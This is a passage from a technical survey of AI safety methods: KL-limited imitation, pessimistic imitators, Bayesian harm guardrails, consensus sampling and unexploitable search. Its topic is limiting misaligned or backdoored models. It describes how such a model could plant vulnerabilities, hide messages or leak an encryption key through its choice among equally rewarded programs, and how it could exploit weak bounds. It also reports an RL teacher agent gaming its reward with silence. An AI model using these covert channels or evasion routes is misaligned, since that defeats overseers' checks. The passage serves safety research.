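A ratio cap has the same gap. With a cap of 100, the optimiser can write the program up to 1% of the time. The bound Q(B) ≤ C·P(B) still holds, but P(B) is the imitator's base rate of 10⁻⁴, not the engineers' base rate of zero.

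Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that training an imitator makes KL divergence small in only one direction. Training penalises the imitator heavily for missing something the demonstrator does, but hardly at all for adding something the demonstrator never does. KL divergence also has no triangle inequality, so an optimiser can be close to an imitator that is close to the demonstrator and still be infinitely far from the demonstrator.

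Protection grows slowly with more data. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has not occurred in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2). The estimate is therefore about 10⁻⁴ after ten thousand programs without the flaw, and about 10⁻⁶ after a million. This increase in data raises the minimum KL divergence an optimiser needs to produce the flaw every time from only 9.2 nats to 13.8. In an unfamiliar situation, few of those programs are relevant, so the probability may be much higher.

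### Simple policies after unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove a general result for an idealised imitator. Trusted people take the first k actions in one long sequence of actions and observations, and then an optimiser takes over. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the people choose their actions. It gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2^−length, where length is the size of the hypothesis's program in bits, and updates the weights on what the people did. This is a form of Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of prediction that favours simple explanations. The KL limit applies to all the optimiser's actions together, under the observations that make the divergence largest.

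Theorem 1 is about what becomes possible after an *unprecedented* event E, one that has not happened before in the sequence. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. For any value v below the best that the optimiser could expect, some policy has an expected value above v and a KL divergence from the imitator of less than

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(target) + d bits.

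Here U is the utility function, the target is a number that encodes v, and d is a constant that covers the code for a search algorithm and Bayes' rule. In nats the limit is Δ·log 2. (The published statement divides by log 2, but the proof supports the tighter figure.)

The proof takes any hypothesis about the demonstrator and adds an instruction to search for a policy worth more than v once E has happened, and then follow it. The new program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can favour one over the other. When E happens, at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's total weight is on hypotheses that switch to the high-scoring policy. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives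 it. This limits both the KL divergence and each individual probability ratio, so a ratio cap of 2^Δ would not exclude the policy either.

The number of demonstrations, k, does not appear in the bound. With more demonstrations, some of the simple events will already have happened, but others are still to come. Even reaching a particular time step counts as an event, and some very large step numbers have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An optimiser can imitate people until such an event without using any of its budget, and then use all of it.

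How much this matters depends on the size of the limit. A total limit of 10 nats covers a Δ of only about 14 bits, which is hardly enough to describe a search algorithm. But a limit of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10,000 nats over a million tokens, which covers about 14,000 bits. The theorem shows only that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit. Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments to claim that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because an agent could get it by taking control of the reward signal.

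### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in a real language model, the version of Mixtral-8x7B trained only to predict text. The model played a student in a conversation, and a reinforcement learning agent played the teacher. A small classifier rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the agent's reward was that rating, between 0 and 1. Mixtral was also the reference policy for the teacher's words. The agent's design limited its total KL divergence from that policy to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. The researchers did three training runs with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

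The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a long run of empty turns gives a steady reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few turns to establish mutual silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it used almost none of the remaining budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more turns. With 10 nats, it could do only part of this.

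When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total KL budget, the KL divergence per token halved. Yet empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original model a better teacher than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

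Ten nats correspond to a ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that as many as one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student, so they infer that the agent is further from the people who wrote the training data than from Mixtral. This is an informed guess, because they did not count such conversations. The experiment shows that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern it would rarely start on its own, with only a small KL divergence. However, the teacher's silence was condescending rather than catastrophic, and its simplicity did not come from its high reward, so the theoretical argument's link between high reward and simplicity remains untested.

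### Pessimistic imitation

One remedy is an imitator that underestimates the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) rank hypotheses about the demonstrator by posterior weight, which is their weight given the data so far. A hypothesis belongs to the *top set* if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The *pessimistic Bayesian imitator* gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it.

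The table shows a case with two equally weighted hypotheses, both in the top set.

| Next program | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary program B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Program without access controls | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the hypotheses' probabilities, so it can write the dangerous program if any hypothesis gives it a nonzero probability. The pessimistic imitator never writes that program, because under one of the hypotheses the demonstrator never would. Its probabilities add up to 0.8 because the hypotheses disagree, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks the demonstrator to choose. Scaling its probabilities up to sum to 1 instead would give program A a probability of 0.625, which is too high if hypothesis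 2 is correct.

If the true demonstrator has prior weight w, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the pessimistic probability of an action never exceeds the true one. This implies Theorem 4 of *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, which states that any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. The imitator's probabilities are the denominators in the divergence, and replacing them with the demonstrator's, which are at least as large, cannot increase it.

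The same reasoning applies to a ratio cap. If an optimiser makes no output more than C times as likely as the pessimistic imitator does, it also makes no output more than C times as likely as the demonstrator does. The probability of harm is then at most C times the demonstrator's base rate, and any action the demonstrator never takes has probability zero. A KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the demonstrator, but it is still weak on rare events.

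### The price of asking for help

An optimiser that must always act cannot stay close to a pessimistic imitator. In the example above, the imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8, so any policy that never asks for help is at least log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, away from it at each such step. Such a policy would use up a budget of 10 nats within 45 such steps. The guarantee therefore depends on someone being able to take over, or on the optimiser being able to abstain.

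Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A·α^−3·(24/w + 12).

Requests can continue forever even if the sum of the cubes of θ is finite. If θ fell as one over the square root of the step number, its cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the demonstrator would get about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

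In a toy test, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It started with 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's choices and used α = 10⁻¹⁴. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation. Across 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. If all hypotheses started with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to predict how much help a system needs in practice.

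Rare catastrophes make the choice of α harder. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million. Then α must be below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the chance that this hypothesis ever drops out of the top set below one in a billion. With α that small, the top set can contain extremely implausible hypotheses, and any one of them can block an action.

Help from the demonstrator also weakens the bound on harm, even when that help is perfect. An action's total probability is its pessimistic probability plus θ times the demonstrator's probability, so it can be up to 1 + θ times the demonstrator's probability. If θ is 0.2 at each of 100 steps, these factors can multiply to about 80 million. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but their constants are huge. Even for one step with two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.01, their bound falls below 1 only for events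 whose probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻²¹⁴.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must avoid irreparable mistakes and can consult a mentor. In general, any algorithm either keeps asking for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn where mistakes are harmless, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can shrink towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a rule under which the agent acts alone if the current state is close to one on which the mentor has already given relevant advice, and otherwise asks. This rule depends on a good measure of closeness, because two programs may look alike but differ in one important line.

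#### Using novelty as an alarm

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the mechanism behind Theorem 1 to decide when a trusted mentor takes over from the agent. True rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a simple unprecedented event, hypotheses that predict −L from then on still have noticeable weight, because no earlier data could count against them. This lowers the agent's expected reward, and the mentor acts in the agent's place whenever that expectation is −1 or below.

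If L is at least 2^(K(E)+c), for some constant c, the agent's own optimisation never triggers the event E before a mentor has done so. The expected number of these safety handovers is at most L·log(1/w)/(1 − γ), where w is now the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the agent's per-step discount factor. Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles both the required L and the limit on handovers. If L is a million, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is about seven billion. The agent is also uncomputable, has not been tested experimentally, and avoids beneficial novelty as well as harmful novelty.

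#### The lack of a practical version

Pessimistic imitation has a similar gap between theory and practice. Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a reference policy for a language model, because nobody knew how to approximate the top set tractably. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a step towards this, but hesitate to recommend one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. Several networks trained on the same data may all miss the same hypothesis. Ebtekar and Cohen mention that in 2025 Xu and colleagues trained neural networks to be pessimistic, though in a different context.

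A reference policy that faithfully imitated people would still limit performance, because a policy that stays close to people cannot also act in radically inhuman ways. Cohen and colleagues expect "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" at best.

### Bayesian bounds on harm

Pessimism can also apply to predictions of harm instead of predictions of what people would do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. The guardrail estimates this bound from a set of theories about the world, each of which has a posterior weight and predicts a probability of harm for each action.

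The simplest result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. With enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. But the result does not specify how much data is enough, and its assumption fails when an agent changes its behaviour as it learns, because this changes the distribution of its data.

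The *weak bound* drops the assumption of independence. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. The expected value of one over its posterior weight never rises, which implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight never falls below δw at any time. When that holds,

true harm probability ≤ max (posterior weight × predicted harm)/(δw),

where the maximum runs over all theories. The true theory is one of them, and its posterior weight divided by δw is at least 1. The bound is often useless because the denominator is so small. If w is one in a million and δ is 1%, a single theory with a posterior weight of one half that predicts harm once in ten million actions already pushes the bound to 5.

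The *cautious bound* uses only theories that remain plausible under the test that defines the pessimistic imitator's top set. If α is below δw, the true theory stays among these plausible theories at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The true harm probability is then at most the highest that any of them predicts.

Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and predict that a proposed program will cause harm with probability 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 0.2 respectively. The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is about 0.002. With α = 0.05, the third theory drops out and the bound is 10⁻⁴. With α = 0.004, it stays in and the bound is 0.2, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% would block the program. If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.1, the smaller α would guarantee at least a 95% probability of keeping it in the set, and the larger α would guarantee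 only 50%. The weak bound at 95% would be 0.4.

#### The premises of the bound

The true theory must have some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise, in which a fair coin is tossed repeatedly but the only theories considered are that it lands heads with probability p or 1 − p, for some p other than one half. The posterior puts almost all its weight on one theory, then on the other, and keeps swinging between them forever. A guardrail using this posterior would at times discard the more cautious theory because of random noise. A realistic set of theories is unlikely to contain an exact description of the world, and whether a good approximation would be enough is an open question.

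The theories must also be able to predict harm. Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce data about harm to future work, but they do analyse one difficulty. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when harm is recorded make identical predictions until the recording fails, and the failure would then count as evidence for the second theory, which is the wrong one. With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to remain in the plausible set until then. If the true theory classifies tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

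The third premise is that a computer can find the posterior and the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough to check each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both. But the theorem does not cover approximation errors, and an agent that proposes many actions may learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate. Even with exact calculation, the guarantee can still fail with probability δ. If a single catastrophe is unacceptable, δ must also be tiny, which again requires a tiny α and an overcautious guardrail.

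#### A test with an exploding game

Bengio and colleagues implemented the guardrail in a small simulated game and published the code. An agent chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on ten hidden bits, which gives 1,024 possible theories. The game explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. Each result is an average over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps.

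With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the theories' predictions, and sometimes worse, with more explosions and less reward.

The theorem guarantees nothing in this game unless α is below 1/1,024. At larger values, the bound still exceeded the true harm probability far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually made the bound too low.

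Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10% per action, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

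## Outputs on which several models agree

A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. A similar rule works with separate models in place of hypotheses. Suppose a company can run five coding models and believes that at least three are safe, but doesn't know which three. If it picks a model at random for each request and the other two always plant a vulnerability, 40% of its programs will be vulnerable. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a sampler that favours outputs several models could have produced, and abstains if it accepts no output. The probability that the sampler produces a harmful output is at most a fixed multiple of the average probability for the safest models.

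### The sampling rule

The operator has k models, assumes that s of them are safe, and allows up to R rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

The sampler returns the first output it accepts. If it rejects R candidates in a row, it abstains.

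Suppose two hostile models each give a vulnerable program a probability of 0.2, and three safe models each give it one in a million. The average of the three smallest probabilities is 10⁻⁶ and the average of all five is about 0.08, so the sampler accepts this program about once in every 80,000 draws of it. If all five models give a program the same probability, the sampler always accepts it.

### The bound on harm

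Let f(y) be the average of all k probabilities and g(y) the average of the s smallest. A round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability

f(y)·g(y)/f(y) = g(y).

If a hostile model raises the probability of its vulnerable program, the sampler draws that program more often but accepts it proportionally less often.

Now take the harm set B and any s of the models. For every output, the s smallest probabilities have an average no higher than that of the probabilities these s models give. Adding up over B, the chance that a round returns a harmful output is at most the average harm probability of these s models. This is true for any choice of s models, including the safest ones. There are at most R rounds, so

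Q(B) ≤ R × (average harm probability of the safest s models).

If k = 5, s = 3, R = 10 and each safe model produces one harmful output in a million, the probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁵, whatever the other two models do.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the sampler behaves exactly as if the safe models had written R drafts and someone who knew all k distributions had picked one draft or none. The worst case is therefore the same as for best-of-N with a malicious selector and N = R. This means the sampler satisfies a ratio cap of R with the average of the safe models as the reference policy, even though nobody knows which models are safe.

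The bound depends on choosing s correctly. If only two of the five models are safe but the operator sets s to 3, the average includes a hostile model and the bound can exceed 1. A smaller s is safer but leads to more abstention. At s = 1, a single model can block any output by giving it zero probability.

#### No reward and no harm judge

The sampler never scores an output or labels it harmful. The inequality holds for every harm set, so it covers vulnerabilities that no test or reviewer could find. Kalai and colleagues designed the method for such cases, including *steganography*, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text or images. A model that encodes a message in an image gives that image a much higher probability than the other models do.

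The sampler also rejects unusually good outputs that only one model would produce. Kalai and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because the model that produces such an output could be the malicious one. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the American standards agency NIST adopted because it seemed the best design. Years later it emerged that the generator contained a backdoor for the National Security Agency.

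### How often the sampler abstains

Let Z be the probability that a round accepts its candidate, which is the sum of g(y) over all outputs. The sampler abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R.

With Z = 0.3 and R = 10, this is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

Z also gives a tighter bound on harm. The exact multiplier on g(B) is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which never exceeds either R or 1/Z. With Z = 0.3 and R = 10, the multiplier is 3.2, so the harm probability in the example is at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Even with unlimited rounds, that probability could not exceed 3.3 × 10⁻⁶.

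When Z is tiny, the bound of R times the average can be misleading, because it counts abstentions as safe outputs. Suppose Z is one in 10,000, R is 10 and the bound is 10⁻⁵. The sampler then answers only about one request in 1,000, and up to 1% of its answers can be harmful. A user who resubmits a request until the sampler answers therefore faces up to a 1% chance of a harmful answer.

The acceptance rate in each round, Z, depends on the *overlap* of the safe models, which is the sum over all outputs of the lowest probability that any of these models gives each output. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never produce the same output have an overlap of 0. If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap divided by s, the number of safe models. For example, if two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the sampler abstains after R rounds with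 probability at most 0.9^R, which is below 1% for 44 rounds.

Hostile models can push Z down to this limit by giving zero probability to everything the safe models write. With k = 5 and s = 3, Z is then only one third even if the three safe models are identical, and the operator needs an overlap of 0.9 to guarantee a Z of 0.3. Without a safe majority, hostile models can make the sampler abstain every time.

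### Where the guarantee weakens

#### Shared flaws

Consensus does not protect against a harm that the safe models also produce often. In a talk on the method, Kalai (2025) gives the example of models that attackers can manipulate 5% of the time, for which a factor of 10 makes the guarantee of little use. Ordinary security flaws are also too common for the method, but it is better suited to planted vulnerabilities and hidden messages, because an aligned model should almost never produce them.

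An attacker must plant a backdoor in more than k − s of the models, which here means three of the five. Jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training, are a harder problem because some work on many models at once. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested a different kind of committee and found that seven dissimilar models reduced the success rate of attacks from 73.8% to 19.3%. Separate training data can make some flaws less likely to be shared. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses models trained on disjoint parts of a dataset, so that a single poisoned example reaches only one of them.

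#### Long outputs

Two safe models may write equally good programs and still almost never give similar probabilities to the same program. Suppose they differ only in a small stylistic choice, where one picks the first of two options 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for a single choice, about 0.04 for 100 independent choices, and about two in ten billion for 1,000, so the sampler almost always abstains on programs with that many choices.

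Kalai and colleagues point out that good models adapt to what they have already written. If a model keeps to the style of its first few lines, the difference matters only once and the overlap stays near 0.8. But they report that experiments by Vyas, Kakade and Barak found very little overlap between language models, even those trained with the same procedure.

Those experiments come from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which consensus sampling builds on. The method splits a dataset so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, trains a model on each half, and samples from the region where the two models agree. For any given work, one of the models has never seen it and is very unlikely to reproduce it. The combined model's probability of reproducing the work can exceed that model's by only a limited factor. In the version that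 Cohen (2025) analyses in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, this factor is at most one over the two models' overlap, so an overlap of 0.1 allows at most a tenfold increase.

Lack of overlap is less of a problem for short, tightly specified answers such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. For longer text, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards a common distribution. A small, trusted model could write the output using short hints from the larger models, and the larger models could then check whether the result is valid. This would increase overlap, but a hint from a hostile model can still influence what the small model writes, so the bound depends on how the small model behaves when it receives such hints.

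They also suggest multiplying the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. This makes abstention much rarer, but the guaranteed cap rises from R to 2^L·R. With L = 10 and R = 10, the cap is 10,240, so a harm probability of one in a million among the safe models gives a bound of about 1%. The argument for accepting such a weak bound is that a hostile model that doesn't know the safe models' distributions probably can't cause harm as often as the bound allows.

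#### Exact probabilities

The sampler needs the probability that each model gives to a complete output. Anyone with a language model's weights can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, but many commercial services don't provide token probabilities. The calculation is also difficult for models that reason before answering, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it.

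The reported probabilities must also match the distribution the model actually samples from. Suppose a hostile model always writes the same vulnerable program but reports a probability of one in a million for it, and the other four models also give it one in a million. All five numbers are equal, so the sampler accepts the program whenever it draws it, which happens in at least one round in five. The operator therefore has to run the models and calculate the probabilities independently, instead of trusting whoever supplies them.

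#### Repeated requests

The bound applies to each request separately. Kalai and colleagues show that the hostile models can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information through one answer, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10. At that rate, 20 answers could leak a 67-bit number. Cohen proves that copyright protection has the same weakness, since a model can satisfy the ratio bound on every prompt and still let a user recover training data word for word from a fixed series of prompts that each reveal a few bits.

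### Experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary images and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the full number from all 150 images that contained one. With s = 2, the sampler never returned an image with a hidden number in 30 trials, whereas picking a source at random would return one a third of the time. The sampler abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

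The researchers call the experiment a sanity check, and it was easy in two ways. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. The third source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image a probability of 0, which made its images very easy to reject. Under these conditions Z is one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results are consistent with these rates, given the small sample. With 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of hidden messages extends to 12%.

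A second experiment ran 20,000 trials per setting on random 64-bit strings from a uniform source, a slightly biased source, and a source that hid a message of 1 to 16 bits. The sampler suppressed long messages much more than short ones. The bound implies this because a safe source produces a given one-bit message half the time by chance, but a given 16-bit message only once in about 65,000 outputs. Neither experiment tested independently trained language models on long text, where low overlap is the main concern.

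### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, first released in December 2025, argue that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. They also argue that hostile models can make it worse by giving very low probabilities to safe answers, which lowers the acceptance probability of those answers relative to unsafe ones. The bound of R times the safe average still holds, because it applies however the hostile models behave. But the manipulation removes safe answers, so the sampler abstains more and a larger share of its remaining answers may be harmful.

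Reliable Consensus Sampling is an alternative that never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps a record of the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it shortlists the s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if R is smaller than s. For each shortlisted candidate, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assigned to it, and it returns the candidate with the highest total.

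This adds a term to the bound:

Q(B) ≤ R × (average harm probability of the safest s models) + (1 − Z)^R·ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the final step returns a harmful output. Cui and colleagues treat the new term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But with Z = 0.3 and R = 10 it can be as large as 2.8%, which is 2,800 times the original bound of 10⁻⁵. Reducing (1 − Z)^R to 10⁻⁵ would take 33 rounds at Z = 0.3, and about 115,000 rounds at Z = 10⁻⁴.

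The final step can also favour hostile models when the safe ones rarely agree. Suppose three safe models have practically no outputs in common, while two hostile ones always write the same vulnerable program. Consensus sampling would almost always abstain. In the new method, all the candidates have acceptance probabilities near zero, so the shortlist of three may be close to random. A random shortlist would include the vulnerable program about 78% of the time, and the final step would then select it because two models give it a probability of 1.

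#### The simulated evidence

Cui and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 8,000 repetitions. They built the safe models' distributions from three Qwen models' outputs on two sets of harmful requests, and altered those distributions to represent the unsafe models. Their *safe rate* is the share of runs in which the final answer came from a safe model. The table gives their averages as percentages, with the share of answers from unsafe models calculated as the remainder.

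| Setting | Method | From safe models | From unsafe models | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Safe majority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| Half the models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 16 | 12 | 73 |
| Half the models unsafe | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1 | 16 | 83 |
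| Unsafe models collude | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 68 | 32 | 0 |

The new method answers every request, and a larger share of its answers comes from safe models. But it also returns answers from unsafe models more often per request, about twice as often in the first and third settings. For a catastrophic harm, the new method would be worse than the earlier one, because abstaining does little damage compared with the harm itself.

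The source of an answer is also a poor measure of harm. Consensus sampling can safely return an unsafe model's answer if the safe models would have written the same thing about as often, and a safe model can occasionally write something harmful. Cui and colleagues chose not to judge the content of the answers, so their simulations don't measure the probability of a harmful output, which is what the bound limits.

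They also describe an extension that learns from feedback. When someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the system excludes the model that gave it the highest probability from similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models it identified as unsafe really were. This extension needs a harm judge, so it can't learn from the undetectable harms for which Kalai and colleagues designed the original method.

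## Choosing among equally rewarded solutions

Consensus sampling needs several models, some of them safe. A developer with only one capable model has nothing to compare it with, and if that model is misaligned, it can exploit any choice among equally rewarded solutions. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, propose a training game intended to make such a model choose among them at random.

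### Exploitable search in code and research advice

In the coding example, a misaligned model uses its search to return programs that pass every test but also contain a vulnerability or a hidden message. Pfau and Irving's main example is a model that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Each recommendation may be sound, yet the model may consistently fail to mention problems the researchers have overlooked.

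A commenter on the forum where the proposal appeared objected that this is *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, because advice that mentioned the overlooked problem would win a side-by-side comparison if judges could recognise the problem. The commenter preferred the example of an answer that does as well as possible on everything anyone can check but also subtly sabotages the experiment. The reply said that comparing answers fails when the model can easily find a harmful answer but nobody can find an argument that exposes it, or when the harm builds up over many steps, each of which looks fine to a judge who can't see the others.

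The proposal is for low-stakes tasks, where a single bad output is tolerable. Pfau and Irving expect that in a high-stakes setting, any method able to rule out every vulnerability would also solve exploitable search.

### A secret reward and a covert channel

Let R(x, y) be the visible reward, between 0 and 1, for output y on task x. Finding the best possible output is usually infeasible, so Pfau and Irving compare agents with an efficient one whose average reward is near-optimal. A misaligned agent stays within some small ε of that average while pursuing one of two hidden goals:

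- It maximises a secret second reward, S(x, y).
- It uses its choice of y to encode extra bits, z, that have nothing to do with the task.

If 2^k solutions earn the same reward, an agent that has agreed on a numbering with a receiver can send k bits by choosing which solution to submit. For example, a program with 32 free two-way choices, such as which of two functions comes first, can carry 32 bits. The agent could leak a 128-bit encryption key in four such programs without lowering its test score. UK AISI expects the number of valid solutions to open-ended tasks to grow exponentially with the length of the input, so k grows roughly in proportion to that length.

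An agent can use the same freedom to pursue a secret reward. If it has 2^20 equally good programs to choose from, it can always return one with a property that only one program in a million has.

Pfau and Irving think that blocking the secret reward roughly follows from blocking the channel. An agent free to follow either a harmful policy or a harmless one could choose between them based on a hidden bit, and its outputs would reveal the bit. So if no hidden bit can noticeably affect the outputs, the two policies must be nearly identical.

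Nearly identical output distributions can still differ in how often they cause a catastrophe. An agent that switches between never causing harm and causing it in 1% of outputs can send only about 0.005 bits per output through that choice. Ruling out a harm probability of one in a million this way would require limiting the channel to about half a millionth of a bit per output.

### Sampling at random in theory

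If the agent chose uniformly at random among equally rewarded solutions, its choice would carry no message and favour no secret reward. *Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning encourages this by adding a bonus, β·H(Q), to the average reward. The entropy H(Q) = −Σ Q(y)·log Q(y) measures how widely the policy Q spreads its probability. The optimal policy is the same as under a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so it gives equally rewarded outputs equal probability.

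Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are trained for *reward-proportional sampling*, in which an output with twice the reward is twice as likely. Ties are again broken at random. Mediocre outputs can make up most of the samples if there are enough of them, so a developer may have to rescale the reward to sample the best outputs more often.

Pfau and Irving expect the exact optimum to be intractable in most cases, so its properties don't establish that a trained model is safe. They also say that entropy can increase without any gain in safety before training reaches the optimum.

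Suppose a program has 50 variables with two possible names each, and a security check that the model can omit without failing a test. Making all 51 choices at random gives 51 bits of entropy. A model that picks the names at random but always omits the check has 50 bits, or 98% of the maximum.

#### Many forms of the same solution

*Beyond Action Entropy* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in computer models of microbial metabolism. The paper's system adds and removes chemical reactions until a model's predicted growth matches laboratory observations. Different sets of edits often amount to the same repair because some edits are redundant. If two repairs work equally well but one has n equivalent forms and the other has only one, an entropy bonus favours the first by β·log n, which makes it n times as likely at the optimum.

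Their alternative, *quotient entropy*, reduces each set of edits to its essential core, adds up the probabilities of all sets that share a core, and computes the entropy over cores. They tested it on 2,212 metabolic models, with 32 attempts at each.

| Training method | Models with a full repair | Distinct successful repairs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a diversity bonus | 17.9% | 0.50 |
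| Maximum entropy | 17.1% | 0.48 |
| GFlowNet | 13.1% | 0.34 |
| Quotient entropy | 20.1% | 0.57 |

More than 80% of the varied edits from maximum-entropy training and the GFlowNet were duplicates once the researchers reduced them to cores. The small gap between maximum entropy and no bonus is within the variation between training runs. The full quotient method includes other changes, but grouping edits by core seems to matter in itself, because success fell to 18.2% when Gong and colleagues applied the same diversity measure to the raw edits instead.

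The multiplicity effect may also make the exact maximum-entropy policy unsafe. If a vulnerable design has 1,000 equivalent forms and a secure one has 10, choosing uniformly among programs returns the vulnerable design 99% of the time.

Quotient entropy would fix this only with the right grouping. The rule in the metabolic task discards edits that make no difference to the verifier. A similar rule for programs, with the tests as the verifier, could discard the security check, because removing the check doesn't change any test result. Secure and vulnerable versions would then fall into the same group. Quotient entropy ignores how probability divides within a group, so a model could return the vulnerable version every time without losing any of the bonus.

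#### Variety among wrong answers

Entropy can also rise because a model makes a wider variety of mistakes. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, therefore define *effective entropy*, which sums the entropy terms of correct outputs only. They trained two language models on mathematics problems. The larger, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 58.9% accuracy on six benchmarks without an entropy bonus, 59.2% with an ordinary one and 61.1% with effective entropy.

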